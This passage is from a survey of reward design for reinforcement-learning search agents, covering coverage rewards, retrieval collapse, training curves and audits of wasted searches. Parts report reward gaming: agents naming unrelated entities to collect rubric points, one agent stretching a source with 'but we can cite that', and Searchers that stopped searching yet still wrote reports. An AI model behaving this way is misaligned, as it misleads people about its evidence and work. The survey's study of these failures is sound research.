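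Repairing the collection also changed which agent searched more. After training on the incomplete collection, the outcome-only agent averaged 2.23 turns and the IGPO agent 1.67. After training on the complete one, the outcome-only agent averaged 1.72 turns and the IGPO agent 2.99. Anyone who ran this comparison only on the standard copy of Wikipedia would have concluded that IGPO shortens search.

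An incomplete collection also distorts accuracy comparisons. All four agents scored between 35.8 and 36.9 percent when trained and tested on the incomplete collection. On the complete collection, they scored between 44.6 and 49.5 percent, and the outcome-only agent moved from third place to first.

A coverage reward could cause a related problem when a document in the support set is missing from the collection. The agent can't reach full coverage however many times it searches, and rewarding recall gives it no reason to give up.

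### Demonstrations and the recovery from retrieval collapse

Han and colleagues did reward evidence coverage. Their 1.5-billion-parameter agent made about three searches per question, while competing agents made about one or none. Their method, DAVID-GRPO, used 144 attempts per update, compared with 3,072 in earlier work on the same task.

Collapse can also happen with a large budget. Public training logs from the earlier work, which used a large budget and a model of the same size, end with 0.0 valid searches per attempt for ordinary GRPO and 1.0 for Tree-GRPO. A more capable model can avoid collapse even on a small budget. When Han and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 144 attempts per update, the rival methods averaged between 1.7 and 2.4 searches.

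DAVID-GRPO combines three changes:

- During the first 50 training steps, every group includes an expert demonstration alongside the agent's own attempts. There are four demonstrations in total.
- The reward gives equal weight to the answer and to recall of the support set.
- If no attempt in a group earns the full reward, the software takes the best one and cuts it off after the last search that found new evidence. The agent then writes five new endings. If the best of these earns a higher reward than the original, it replaces the worst attempt in the group.

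The third change puts attempts with more complete evidence into the training data, and these attempts will often contain more searches. The change could therefore increase search depth even if the coverage reward alone did not.

Han and colleagues separated these effects by training versions with fewer parts. The table also includes the version in which F1 over documents replaced recall. All versions received the demonstrations. "Complete" is the percentage of questions for which the agent retrieved the entire support set, and "late" is the percentage of its searches that came after that point.

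| Test set | Reward after the demonstrations | Searches | Complete | Late | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Outcome only | 2.52 | 18.5 | 6.4 | 20.8 |
| HotpotQA | Recall added | 2.60 | 27.4 | 9.3 | 23.3 |
| HotpotQA | Recall and resumed attempts | 3.05 | 31.6 | 9.8 | 24.8 |
| HotpotQA | F1 in place of recall | 1.23 | 15.1 | 1.4 | 19.6 |
| MuSiQue | Outcome only | 2.86 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
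| MuSiQue | Recall added | 3.05 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| MuSiQue | Recall and resumed attempts | 3.48 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| MuSiQue | F1 in place of recall | 1.49 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Most of the search depth appeared without the later coverage reward. After the demonstrations, an agent trained on outcome reward alone averaged 2.52 searches on HotpotQA and 2.86 on MuSiQue. Han and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 2.99 searches on HotpotQA right after the demonstrations, before the main training began. They write that small agents still collapse under an outcome reward after the demonstrations, but the agent they cite as evidence had received no demonstrations.

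The demonstrations were also necessary. Without them, the agent collapsed and scored zero on every benchmark, even with the coverage reward. An agent that never retrieves any of the evidence it needs gets the same coverage score on every attempt, so the reward gives it nothing to learn from.

Adding recall to the outcome reward raised search depth by only 0.08 searches on HotpotQA and 0.19 on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA, the share of questions with complete evidence rose by 8.9 percentage points and accuracy by 2.5. The model seems to have gathered evidence better at almost the same depth. Resuming the best attempts then added more than 0.4 searches on each test set and further raised coverage and accuracy.

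The agent did not write more as it searched more. On average across six benchmarks, it wrote 477 tokens per question with the outcome reward, 457 with recall added, and 469 with the full method. The retrieved text grew from 1,282 to 1,479 tokens. Anyone measuring the length of the whole trajectory could have mistaken the extra retrieved text for longer reasoning.

### Why so few searches came after complete evidence

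Han and colleagues point out that only 9.8 percent of the full method's searches on HotpotQA, and 2.6 percent on MuSiQue, came after the agent had found the whole support set. They conclude that the agent mostly uses the additional searches to look for missing evidence.

These percentages are low partly because the agent seldom completed the support set. A search can count as late only if the evidence is already complete, and the agent completed it for 8.2 percent of MuSiQue questions. For most benchmarks, Han and colleagues also used the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which lacks some documents. If a needed document is missing, no search can count as late, however many the agent runs.

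A fairer measure is the number of late searches per question with complete evidence. On HotpotQA, the agent averaged 3.05 searches per question, and 9.8 percent of them were late, which is about 0.30 late searches per question. These all occurred on the 31.6 percent of questions where the evidence was complete, so the average for those questions was about 0.95. The same calculation gives 1.1 for MuSiQue. The agent therefore made about one more search, on average, after it had all the evidence it needed.

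The outcome-only version made almost the same number of late searches, about 0.9 on HotpotQA and 1.1 on MuSiQue. The percentage of late searches is therefore higher under the coverage reward mainly because the agent completes the evidence more often, not because it searches longer afterwards. This is evidence against the claim that rewarding recall taught the agent to add useless searches at the end, but it does not cover failed searches made while evidence was still missing.

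The agent also searched only slightly more when a question required more hops. On MuSiQue, it averaged 3.5 searches for three-hop questions and 3.7 for four-hop questions.

### Replacing recall with F1

Switching from recall to F1 changed search depth much more than adding recall had. Searches fell by more than half on both test sets, to well below the level of the outcome-only version.

Late searches almost disappeared, falling to about 0.1 per question with complete evidence on HotpotQA and 0.2 on MuSiQue. Precision also rose, with 39.1 percent of retrieved documents on HotpotQA belonging to the support set, compared with 28.2 percent under the recall reward.

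But the agent also skipped searches it needed. It found all the evidence for fewer than half as many HotpotQA questions, and its average accuracy over six benchmarks fell from 22.0 to 14.8 percent. A reward that penalizes irrelevant documents discourages unsuccessful searches even when the agent still lacks evidence, and weak agents make many unsuccessful searches.

The reward formula can therefore change search depth even when the model and its demonstrations stay the same. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the formula's effect, because DAVID-GRPO also uses its reward to choose which attempts to resume, and switching to F1 may have changed those choices.

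### Shorter search with a coverage reward

Sun and colleagues rewarded coverage and saw the opposite trend. Their knowledge-graph agents, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, learned first from demonstrations by a larger model, Kimi-K2, and then through reinforcement learning, with four attempts per question and a limit of ten turns. During reinforcement learning, the agents took fewer turns, as mentioned earlier, and their responses became shorter.

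Sun and colleagues interpret this as learning to find more evidence with fewer queries. The final results support the part about finding more evidence. Sun and colleagues compared the full method with a version that had the same demonstrations, training questions and number of attempts but no coverage reward, and averaged the results over three seeds. On GTSQA, a benchmark with annotated evidence, the coverage reward raised coverage from 51.4 to 58.6 percent and correct answers from 47.0 to 50.5 percent. On WikiWebQuestions, it raised coverage from 72.9 to 78.3 percent and correct answers from 74.4 to 76.9 percent.

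The paper does not report the number of turns for the version trained without the coverage reward. That version's searches may also have become shorter, so the experiment cannot show that the coverage reward caused the decline in turns. It does show that searches can become shorter and accuracy can rise when a model is trained with a coverage reward.

The benefit depended on which turns received credit. The table gives results on GTSQA. "Repeats" is the percentage of queries that retrieved a needed triple the agent already had.

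| Training | Correct answers | Coverage | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 46.2 | 49.9 | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning without coverage reward | 47.0 | 51.4 | Not reported |
| Coverage credited to the final turn | 46.7 | 54.3 | 11.8 |
| Credit for every match | 47.0 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| Credit for the first match | 50.5 | 58.6 | 8.6 |

Only first-match credit improved accuracy over training with no coverage reward. Accuracy stayed about the same when coverage was credited to the final turn or when every match was rewarded. With credit on the final turn, queries that found evidence earned no more reward than queries that didn't. Rewarding every match encouraged repeated queries, as described earlier.

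### Why search grew in one experiment and shrank in another

Much of the difference comes from how much the agent searched before training. An agent in retrieval collapse already searches about as little as it can, so any successful training will increase its search depth, while an agent that starts out searching too much can improve by searching less.

Jayadas and colleagues started from the second position. At the beginning of training, their agent made about 6.5 tool calls per question, and between 62 and 68 percent of its attempts hit the 8,192-token limit. An attempt that hits the limit has no answer and scores zero, so a shorter attempt has a better chance of earning a reward. They suggest that the token limit therefore acted as a hidden penalty on length.

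The data fit this explanation. In every run, the share of attempts that hit the limit rose and fell almost exactly with the share that had no valid answer. The pressure should be weaker with exact match, because a finished but slightly wrong answer also scores zero. Agents trained that way kept more of their overlong attempts. But Jayadas and colleagues did not vary the limit, and they note that the model's earlier training may also have favoured concise tool use.

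The knowledge-graph agents of Sun and colleagues made a different kind of extra call. To answer one example question, the agent must find an airline that operates the Embraer 195 and has its hub at the airport named after Margaret Kenyatta's father. The trained agent made nine calls. Four retrieved the facts it needed: the father, the airport, the airline based there and the aircraft it flies. The other five only listed the types of relation available for a person, an airport or an airline.

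An agent that remembered common relation names could skip those five calls and still have complete coverage. First-match credit encourages this, because a call that only lists relations earns no coverage and so gets a lower return than a call in the same attempt that finds a needed fact. Agents that search text have no listing step, so their searches may be harder to shorten without losing evidence.

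DAVID-GRPO instead gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, which favours longer attempts. But the increase of 0.08 to 0.19 searches after adding recall suggests the effect was small in this case.

Unlike both, IGPO can reward a repeated document if rereading it makes the true answer more probable. This could explain some of the 40 percent overlap in the IGPO agent's searches, though its long search histories probably contributed too. In the same audit, the Tree-GRPO agent had an overlap of 27 percent without any information-gain reward, compared with 9 percent for an untrained model that continued from the same histories.

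### How much results vary between runs

Many of these differences come from single training runs. When Han and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter agent with three seeds, its average accuracy was 20.0 percent with a standard deviation of 1.7. The gap to the best rival, at 9.8 percent, is far larger than that deviation, but the 2.0-point gain from resuming attempts is only slightly larger. They don't report how much the number of searches varied across seeds.

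In experiments by Jayadas and colleagues, 9.7 percent of attempts still hit the token limit near the end of training with exact match for one seed, 14.1 percent for another and 35.6 percent for the third. Training with F1 reduced the figure to about 1 percent in every run. A researcher with only the first seed would have concluded that exact match reduces overlong searching almost as well as F1.

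Sun and colleagues have the best evidence on this point for accuracy and coverage. Their gains on GTSQA are several times the standard deviation across three seeds. The comparison of credit rules has no reported spread.

The models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the effect of a coverage reward may change with size. When Han and colleagues added recall to the outcome reward, average accuracy rose from 16.5 to 20.0 percent in their 1.5-billion-parameter agent but fell from 36.0 to 33.5 percent in their 7-billion-parameter agent. Adding resumed attempts as well raised the larger agent's accuracy to 37.7 percent. Han and colleagues do not report how often the larger agent searched when trained without resumed attempts, so it is unclear whether the drop in accuracy came with more searches.

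## Training curves: search turns and text length during training

Few research groups can do several training runs for each reward, but every run produces a log. Researchers therefore often plot the average number of searches, the text length and the reward against training steps, and use the plot to judge the agent's progress.

Search-R1, an early example by Jin and colleagues, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward only for an exact match on the final answer, with no bonus for correct formatting. Here too, the number of searches per question rose during training without a process reward.

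Response length fell sharply over the first 100 steps while the reward rose slightly, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the model dropping filler words. After that, length and reward both rose strongly. Jin and colleagues attribute the later growth in length to the retrieved passages, three for each search, which were counted as part of the response. The growth therefore does not by itself show that the model learned to think for longer.

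### Separating turns from thinking

A simple identity helps in reading such plots:

thinking length = search turns × reasoning tokens per turn

It is exact if the last term means all the agent's reasoning tokens divided by its number of search turns.

Suppose that early in training an agent makes two searches, writes 60 reasoning tokens for each, and gets 400 tokens of text back from each. The table, which omits the queries and the answer, compares two ways the agent's thinking length could double.

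| Stage | Searches | Reasoning tokens per search | Thinking length | Retrieved tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2 | 60 | 120 | 800 | 920 |
| Later, with more searches | 4 | 60 | 240 | 1,600 | 1,840 |
| Later, with more thinking per search | 2 | 120 | 240 | 800 | 1,040 |

The agent's total text length doubles in the second row, although it writes no more reasoning per search than before. In the third row, it writes twice as much reasoning per search, but the total grows by only 13 percent.

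The same division can be applied to real logs. In the longest run by Jayadas and colleagues, the F1-trained agent's tokens per attempt fell 43 percent, from 6,435 to 3,694, while its tool calls fell 48 percent. Tokens per call therefore rose slightly, from about 975 to 1,090. The attempts became shorter because the agent searched less, as Jayadas and colleagues also conclude.

Average text length per turn can also be misleading. If an agent writes 100 tokens of planning before its first search and 40 before each later one, its average falls from 70 tokens over two searches to 55 over four, although it reasons just as much at each step. Plotting the first, second and third turns separately would avoid this.

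More thinking per turn does not guarantee better reasoning either. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) retrained Search-R1 with its original prompt, which has the model write its reasoning inside special tags. In one run, the number of these tags surged as performance collapsed. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of tags correlated with reward at 0.43, compared with about −0.05 in a stable run. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model learned to produce more tags because they happened to coincide with reward. A prompt without the instruction to reason made training more stable and raised average accuracy from 40.3 to 42.2 percent.

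Turn counts also depend on how a turn is defined. In *SimRec* (2026), which trains an agent to recommend products, tool calls rose from 2.43 to 5.19 per session, but about three quarters of the increase came from calls that inspect a product's details or look up the user's preferences. In *VGR-Searcher* (2026), which searches for both text and images, the agent can send several queries in one turn, and each is counted separately. It made about 2.3 tool calls per turn both early and late in training. If such an agent started sending its queries one at a time, its number of turns would rise even if it sent no additional queries.

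### A citation reward under which search kept growing

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a reward that resembles evidence coverage, and the agents made more and more tool calls as training went on. The agents browse the live web, and the curves count searches, page openings and keyword lookups within a page.

The questions are long chains of clues. One starts from an organisation that raises money for three health institutions, leads through a city famous for its stone buildings to a scenic road along a river, and asks which body took over the road in the early 1970s. Before training, a language model splits each question into single-hop statements, called rubrics, with placeholders for the people, places and organisations the agent has to identify. During training, the reward system scores the agent's final response in three steps:

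1. A judge model checks whether the response names each hidden entity. A rubric can count only if the response names every entity in it.
2. The software collects what the agent read on the pages it cites, up to a maximum of 20 pages. The judge then decides whether this text supports each rubric with the names filled in.
3. Starting from the agent's answer, the software follows links between entities and supported rubrics. It discards any rubric that it cannot reach from the answer.

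The rubric score is the share of all rubrics that pass. Unlike plain coverage, it gives no credit for a useful page that the agent found but did not cite. The intermediate names also do not have to match a reference, so a wrong entity can pass if the cited text fits the clue. In a manual check of 164 rubric decisions, the judge's decisions matched the human assessment 95.1 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues call this score a citation-aware rubric reward, or CaRR, and the training method C-GRPO. For a correct answer,

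total reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × rubric score / best rubric score in the group

A wrong answer earns zero, whatever evidence the agent cites. If the best attempt in a group satisfies eight of ten rubrics, a correct answer that satisfies four earns 0.85, and one that satisfies eight earns 1.

When every attempt in a group is correct, only the rubric scores differ, and their weight cancels out as it did for the coverage bonuses. On questions the agent always answers correctly, the reward therefore only encourages the agent to cite more evidence.

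Zhang and colleagues compared C-GRPO with plain GRPO, starting from the same supervised models and using the same 2,234 questions. Tool calls fell at first with both methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the limits on tokens and tool calls, since any attempt that exceeds them scores zero. Tool calls then rose slightly under plain GRPO before falling again, but kept rising under C-GRPO. The outcome reward was slightly higher under C-GRPO during the same period.

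The two methods had the same starting point and data, so this controlled comparison of their curves is good evidence that the rubric reward caused the difference in tool calls. However, Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the results vary across training seeds. It is harder to establish what the agent gained from the extra calls.

### Checking facts or collecting points

Zhang and colleagues believe that the C-GRPO agent was checking its answers and that plain GRPO had taught its agent to take shortcuts. Both agents correctly gave the St. Lawrence Parks Commission as the answer to the question about the scenic road. The plain GRPO agent took 21 rounds. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul as candidates for the stone-built city, then answered without identifying the city. The C-GRPO agent took 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited a source for each clue.

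The accuracy results fit this account. Zhang and colleagues tested their 30-billion-parameter agents on four benchmarks, including the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, a set of very hard web-search questions. They ran the tests at the training context length of 64,000 tokens and again at twice that length. The table shows average accuracy over the four benchmarks.

| Agent | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
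|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Plain GRPO | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| C-GRPO | 38.2 | 43.0 |

With the longer context, the plain GRPO agent was no better than the model it started from. An agent that stops at an early answer gains little from extra context. The C-GRPO agent gained almost five points from the longer context, so at least some of its extra effort probably helped it to answer. However, the rubric reward also makes training favour well-supported correct answers over lucky guesses, which could improve accuracy even without more tool calls.

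The agent may also have been collecting evidence to satisfy more rubrics. On a set of BrowseComp questions that all the agents solved, the C-GRPO agent cited 4.3 pages and satisfied 5.2 of 10.1 rubrics on average. The plain GRPO agent cited 3.5 pages and satisfied 4.0 rubrics, and the model before reinforcement learning cited 3.8 and satisfied 4.5. These figures can't distinguish the two explanations, because C-GRPO rewards satisfied rubrics and both explanations therefore predict more of them. Since all the agents solved these questions, the extra evidence also made no difference to whether the answers were correct.

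Weaker versions of the reward did lead the agent to collect points. When Zhang and colleagues removed the third step, their 4-billion-parameter agent learned to name entities that fitted a single clue but had nothing to do with its answer, and average accuracy fell from 36.6 to 31.9 percent. When they also rewarded wrong answers for satisfying rubrics, accuracy fell to 27.1 percent, below the 28.7 percent of plain GRPO. They attribute this to groups with few correct answers, where a wrong answer that satisfied many rubrics could get a positive advantage. Raising the rubric weight from 0.3 to 0.5 also reduced accuracy, to 32.4 percent.

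The full reward stops agents from earning credit for unconnected facts, but an agent can still stretch a source to fit a clue. One BrowseComp question concerns a pair of married spies, one of whom blew his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The C-GRPO agent found an article in which an old acquaintance recognised him in Shanghai. In its final reasoning, it noted the mismatch and continued, "but we can cite that". It gave the right answer after 54 rounds, whereas the plain GRPO agent guessed wrongly after 37. The longer search seems to have included both useful checking and some stretching of sources to fit clues, which a plot of tool calls would not distinguish.

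### Shorter responses and a rising reward

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend in *QuarkMedSearch*. They further trained an existing 30-billion-parameter search agent for Chinese medical search. A correct answer earns 1, or 0.8 if its format is wrong, and an incorrect answer earns 0. There is no reward for coverage.

Response length fell steadily during reinforcement learning while the reward rose. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, tool calls per correct answer fell from 28.1 to 24.0 and accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points. On the English version, calls per correct answer fell from 40.0 to 37.1 and accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent had dropped redundant calls and searched in a more targeted way. In the earlier supervised training, they had kept only the shortest correct trajectory for each question, so the agent was not especially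 wordy when reinforcement learning began.

Zhang and colleagues also saw tool calls fall under an outcome reward while accuracy rose at the training length, but they took the drop as a sign that the agent was learning shortcuts. The weakness appeared only when they gave the agent more room than it had in training. Lin and colleagues similarly gave their agent more room by clearing its history when it ran out of space and letting it start again within the remaining tool budget. This raised accuracy by about ten points on both versions of BrowseComp, so their agent could still benefit from further searching. Without the same test on the agent before reinforcement learning, we can't tell whether training made it better or worse at using extra searches.

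Tool and context limits may explain part of the fall in length, as they may have for Jayadas and colleagues. The agent finished only 58.0 percent of the English questions within these limits before reinforcement learning, and 63.5 percent afterwards. The knowledge-graph agents discussed earlier also took fewer turns as their reward rose, although they did receive a coverage reward.

A rising reward can also be misleading. When Lin and colleagues added the format score to the reward whether or not the answer was correct, the format score rose throughout training while correctness fluctuated without a clear trend. Jayadas and colleagues compared agents trained with different reward formulas. Early in one set of runs, their three agents all had between 4.5 and 4.8 percent exact matches, but their average rewards were 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113 because the formulas gave different amounts of partial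 credit.

With a coverage reward, the total reward can rise because the agent retrieves more of the support set, even if it answers no more questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues plot the outcome and rubric rewards separately, which avoids this ambiguity.

### A searcher that stopped searching

Search can also disappear under an outcome reward. *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used one 4-billion-parameter model in three roles. A Leader splits the question into parts, Searchers look these up and write reports, and an Answerer writes the answer from the reports. In the main method, a previously trained model guides the Searchers' queries and reports. In a comparison run, the Searchers learned only from whether the final answer was correct.

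The table tracks that run over training on a fixed set of 1,000 development questions. The last column is the exact-match score divided by the share of attempts that produced an answer.

| Training step | Attempts without a search (%) | Attempts with an answer (%) | Exact match (%) | Exact match among attempts with an answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 64.8 | 27.0 | 42 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 78.8 | 30.9 | 39 |
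| 300 | 0.5 | 49.9 | 26.0 | 52 |
| 400 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 21.8 | 22 |
| 500 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 19.2 | 19 |

Between steps 300 and 400, the Searchers went from almost always searching to never searching. At step 300, half of the attempts ended without an answer and scored zero. The Searchers may have stopped searching because it was an easy way to finish, and a guess from memory is sometimes right. The table fits this explanation, but *MultiAgent-OPD* does not isolate the effect of each training choice. All three roles share the same weights, so training the Leader and the Answerer also changed the Searchers.

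The Leader received a small bonus when the Searchers searched, but once they had stopped searching in every attempt, all attempts earned the same bonus of zero.

The team never searched in 20,000 test attempts, but it still divided the question and wrote search reports in 99.5 percent of them. A plot of how much text the model wrote could therefore have missed the collapse.

Search turns and text length also diverged in the successful runs. The team trained with the main method made 5.39 searches per question and wrote 697 tokens. A rival version, whose Searchers were trained partly on a judge's scores, searched less but wrote more, with 4.45 searches and 885 tokens. The main method was also more accurate, at 38.7 percent compared with 34.6.

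### Why a curve cannot identify the cause

A training curve shows when a change began. If searches start to rise before the agent has earned any coverage reward, that reward cannot have started the rise. If searches change just after the designer changes the reward, the reward change is a plausible cause. For example, searches fell sharply after Tang and colleagues activated a second reward. But a single curve cannot confirm the cause, because it doesn't show what the same agent would have done without the reward change.

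The mix of questions may also change during training. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes a run in which the pool shifted towards questions that were too hard for the agent. The paper attributes this to the composition of the pool rather than to a decline in the agent. Questions that require a series of dependent searches led to longer trajectories, while questions that compare several things took fewer turns with more queries in each. A change in the mix can therefore change the average number of turns even if the agent treats each question as before.

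Difficulty also complicates comparisons within a run. In *SimRec*, sessions with more tool calls received lower rewards, although the average number of calls more than doubled over training. Harder sessions probably prompt more investigation, so the lower rewards do not show that the extra calls did harm. The rise in average calls does not show that they helped, either. Plotting turns for a fixed set of questions, grouped by number of hops, would remove much of this uncertainty.

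The apparent trend in search turns can depend on the start and end points chosen. *SciLENS* (2026) trains an agent for scientific research with a reward that includes evidence requirements. Its tool calls began at about 48 per question, dipped, climbed to nearly 58 and settled at about 53. The reward rose throughout, so a plot of only the middle of the run would show search deepening as the agent improved, while a plot of only the end would show it becoming more efficient.

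Sudden changes may come from unstable training. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster than PPO, another common training algorithm, but its reward collapsed after many steps. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes the same failure in several other systems and finds that the reward often starts to decline before it collapses.

The training algorithm can change search depth even in runs that do not collapse. Xu and colleagues compared PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Over seven benchmarks, the PPO agent averaged 1.97 searches per question with 42.2 percent accuracy, the GRPO agent 1.44 searches with 43.3 percent, and the REINFORCE agent 1.35 searches with 43.7 percent. On single-hop questions, the PPO agent averaged almost exactly two searches and the REINFORCE agent almost exactly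 one, and both answered 52.0 percent correctly.

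## Audits of search records: whether extra turns find evidence and whether it is used

An audit checks each query and its results in the saved trajectories, because neither a plot of search turns nor an accuracy score shows what the searches returned. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that final-answer scores leave out how often an agent searched, when it stopped and which steps it needed. If the questions have annotated support sets, an audit can also help separate finding evidence from using it.

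### Four ways to count a wasted search

Researchers use at least four measures of wasted searching:

- **Coverage gained per search.** A search that retrieves no new needed document counts as wasted. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, call such a search redundant if it returns only relevant documents the agent already had, and unproductive if it returns no relevant documents at all.
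- **Late searches.** These come after the agent has retrieved the whole support set, the definition that Han and colleagues use. Tang and colleagues count searches after sufficient evidence, and separately count questions where the agent searches although it could answer from memory.
- **Document overlap.** This is the share of returned documents that earlier searches had already returned, as Zhao and colleagues measure it. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) uses a narrower version, which compares successive results only when a judge model decides that the queries were looking for the same missing fact.
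- **Duplicate queries.** Liu and colleagues divide the number of words that two consecutive queries share by the number of distinct words in both. They count a result of 0.85 or more as a repeat.

The first two measures require a support set, but the other two need only the queries and results, so they also work on the open web.

These measures can give different results for the same search. In an invented example, an agent has to find out where the architect of the Tarn Street Library was born. The support set has two pages. One is about the library and names Ida Venn as the architect, and the other has Venn's biography. The retriever returns three pages per search.

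| Search | Query | Pages returned | Coverage afterwards | Pages seen before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | architect of Tarn Street Library | The library's page and two unneeded pages | 1/2 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | who designed the Tarn Street Library | The library's page, one old unneeded page and one new one | 1/2 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | where was the architect Ida Venn born | Three new pages about other people called Venn | 1/2 | 0 of 3 |
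| 4 | where was the library architect Ida Venn born | Venn's biography and two pages from search 3 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | Ida Venn childhood home | Three new unneeded pages | 1 | 0 of 3 |

Searches 2, 3 and 5 added no coverage, so an auditor could report that 60 percent of the searches were wasted. Counting only late searches as wasted gives 20 percent, because only search 5 was late. Overlap is high for searches 2 and 4. The duplicate-query rule flags only search 4, because it shares seven of eight distinct words with search 3, but search 4 found the missing biography.

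### Long searches that find nothing new

The measures also give different results on real search records. Liu and colleagues audited six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, human annotators marked an average of 6.1 relevant documents, including 2.9 that are sufficient to work out the answer.

For each of the six agents, between 77.5 and 93.6 percent of searches found no new relevant document. But near-identical consecutive queries made up at most 1.5 percent of queries for five agents and 5.0 percent for the sixth. An audit that looked only for such repeats would have missed almost all of the searches that found nothing new.

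A reworded query often returns the same documents. *ITER* (2026) examined 26,482 trajectories from one search agent, with ten results per search. All ten results were new in the first search, but on average only 7.6 were new in the second, 6.6 in the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onwards.

Liu and colleagues found that trajectories with wrong answers were about two to three times as long as those with right answers. In roughly half to two thirds of the wrong ones, the agent never found a document sufficient to answer the question. Continuing to search was reasonable in those cases, although the queries weren't working.

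Searches are more likely to be wasteful after an agent has found its first sufficient document. Between 58 and 74 percent of these later searches added nothing new, though some may have been useful checks.

Difficulty also affects any comparison between long and short trajectories. When agents gave different answers to the same question, those that were right had made 14 fewer searches on average. Liu and colleagues think that failure causes long searches at least as much as the reverse. An audit can therefore isolate a reward's effect only if the agents come from matched training runs.

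### Rewarding the query that found the evidence

Huang and colleagues carried out matched runs with Qwen3-4B. They first built questions for which they knew the evidence behind every step. To do this, they took pairs of people, places or things that appear in the same Wikipedia sentence and are linked in Wikidata, a public database of facts, by a relation such as "educated at". They then joined these relations into chains or combined them as constraints, as in "Which university did both person A and person B attend?"

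A language model described each starting person or thing without naming it, so the agent had to identify it. For every subquestion, the researchers recorded the answer, the passages that support it and the subquestions it depends on. They used 14,000 questions for training and kept another 1,200 for the audit.

They tested three signals for rewarding retrieval: plain coverage, the stricter version described earlier, and answer match, which only checks whether any retrieved document contains the final answer.

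For each signal, one agent received a bonus for the whole attempt and another received credit on the query that found the evidence. All agents trained on the same questions with the same number of attempts. The table shows average F1 on 3,197 questions from seven benchmarks. The agent trained only on outcome reward scored 51.25.

| Signal | Credit to the whole attempt | Credit to the query | Shuffled credit |
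|---|---|---|---|
| Plain coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 | 52.22 |
| Coverage with earlier steps required | 52.82 | 52.96 | Not tested |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 | 50.39 |

All three signals worked better when the credit went to the query. The best combination, plain coverage with credit to the query, raised F1 by 3.09 points. The gain was 4.81 points on multi-hop questions and 1.23 points on single-hop ones.

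The last column is a control in which the software shuffled the query credits, positive and negative, among attempts at the same search step. The total credit stayed the same, but a query that had found nothing could receive the credit for one that had found evidence.

Shuffling the credit removed about two thirds of the gain from plain coverage. With answer match, the shuffled version did worse than training on outcome reward alone. This is good evidence that the agent learned from which queries had succeeded, since shuffled credit should have worked just as well if the benefit came only from larger or more varied updates to the queries.

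Part of the remaining gain may come from credits that stayed in place, because a random shuffle leaves an average of one credit in its original position. It could also be due to chance, since Huang and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training seeds.

The usual argument for coverage rewards is that they help when every attempt in a group gets the same answer score. When Huang and colleagues gave query credit only in those groups, F1 was 52.07. When they gave it only in groups where the answer scores differed, F1 was 54.02, almost as high as with credit everywhere. Most of the benefit therefore came from groups that already had an outcome signal. However, the two versions did not receive equal amounts of credit, so the difference in F1 may not be due only to the kind of group.

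### More coverage from almost the same number of searches

For the audit, Huang and colleagues compared the outcome-only agent with the best agent on the 1,200 reserved questions.

| Measure | Outcome reward only | Coverage credit on queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 27.51% | 31.97% |
| Questions with no coverage | 616 | 551 |
| Questions with full coverage | 142 | 167 |
| Searches per question | 2.45 | 2.55 |

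Extra searches alone are unlikely to explain the 4.46-percentage-point rise in average coverage, because the agent made only 0.10 more searches per question. If the whole gain came from these searches, each would have had to add about 45 points. The outcome-only agent gained about 11 points per search, so most of the improvement probably came from better queries.

But the agents had little room to search more. The software allowed four turns including the answer, so an agent that searched once per turn could make at most three searches, and the average was already 2.45. With a higher limit, the same reward might have increased search depth more.

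The audit also included 507 questions, out of 1,200, that shared some or all of their annotated evidence with the training set. Both agents trained on the same questions, but only one was rewarded for retrieving that evidence. Coverage on the other 693 questions would show how well the better searching carries over to new evidence, but Huang and colleagues don't report it separately.

The main accuracy gain, in F1, comes from the seven benchmarks, while the coverage gain comes from the reserved questions. It is plausible that better coverage caused the higher F1, but the audit does not show this directly.

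### Splitting an accuracy gain into acquisition and use

An agent can become more accurate because it finds the evidence more often or because it uses the evidence better. A simple calculation separates the two:

accuracy = share with full coverage × accuracy with full coverage + remaining share × accuracy without full coverage

Suppose an agent finds all the evidence for 40 percent of questions. It answers 60 percent of those correctly and 20 percent of the others. Its total accuracy is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36 percent. The table shows three ways it could improve.

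| Change | Questions with full coverage | Accuracy with full coverage | Accuracy without it | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 20% | 36% |
| Finds evidence more often | 60% | 60% | 20% | 44% |
| Uses evidence better | 40% | 80% | 20% | 44% |
| Both | 60% | 80% | 20% | 56% |

The second and third rows have the same total, but only the third shows better evidence use. In the last row, increasing coverage and improving use together add 20 points. If coverage comes first, it adds 8 points and use adds 12. If use comes first, it adds 8 and coverage adds 12. Averaging the two orders assigns 10 points to each change.

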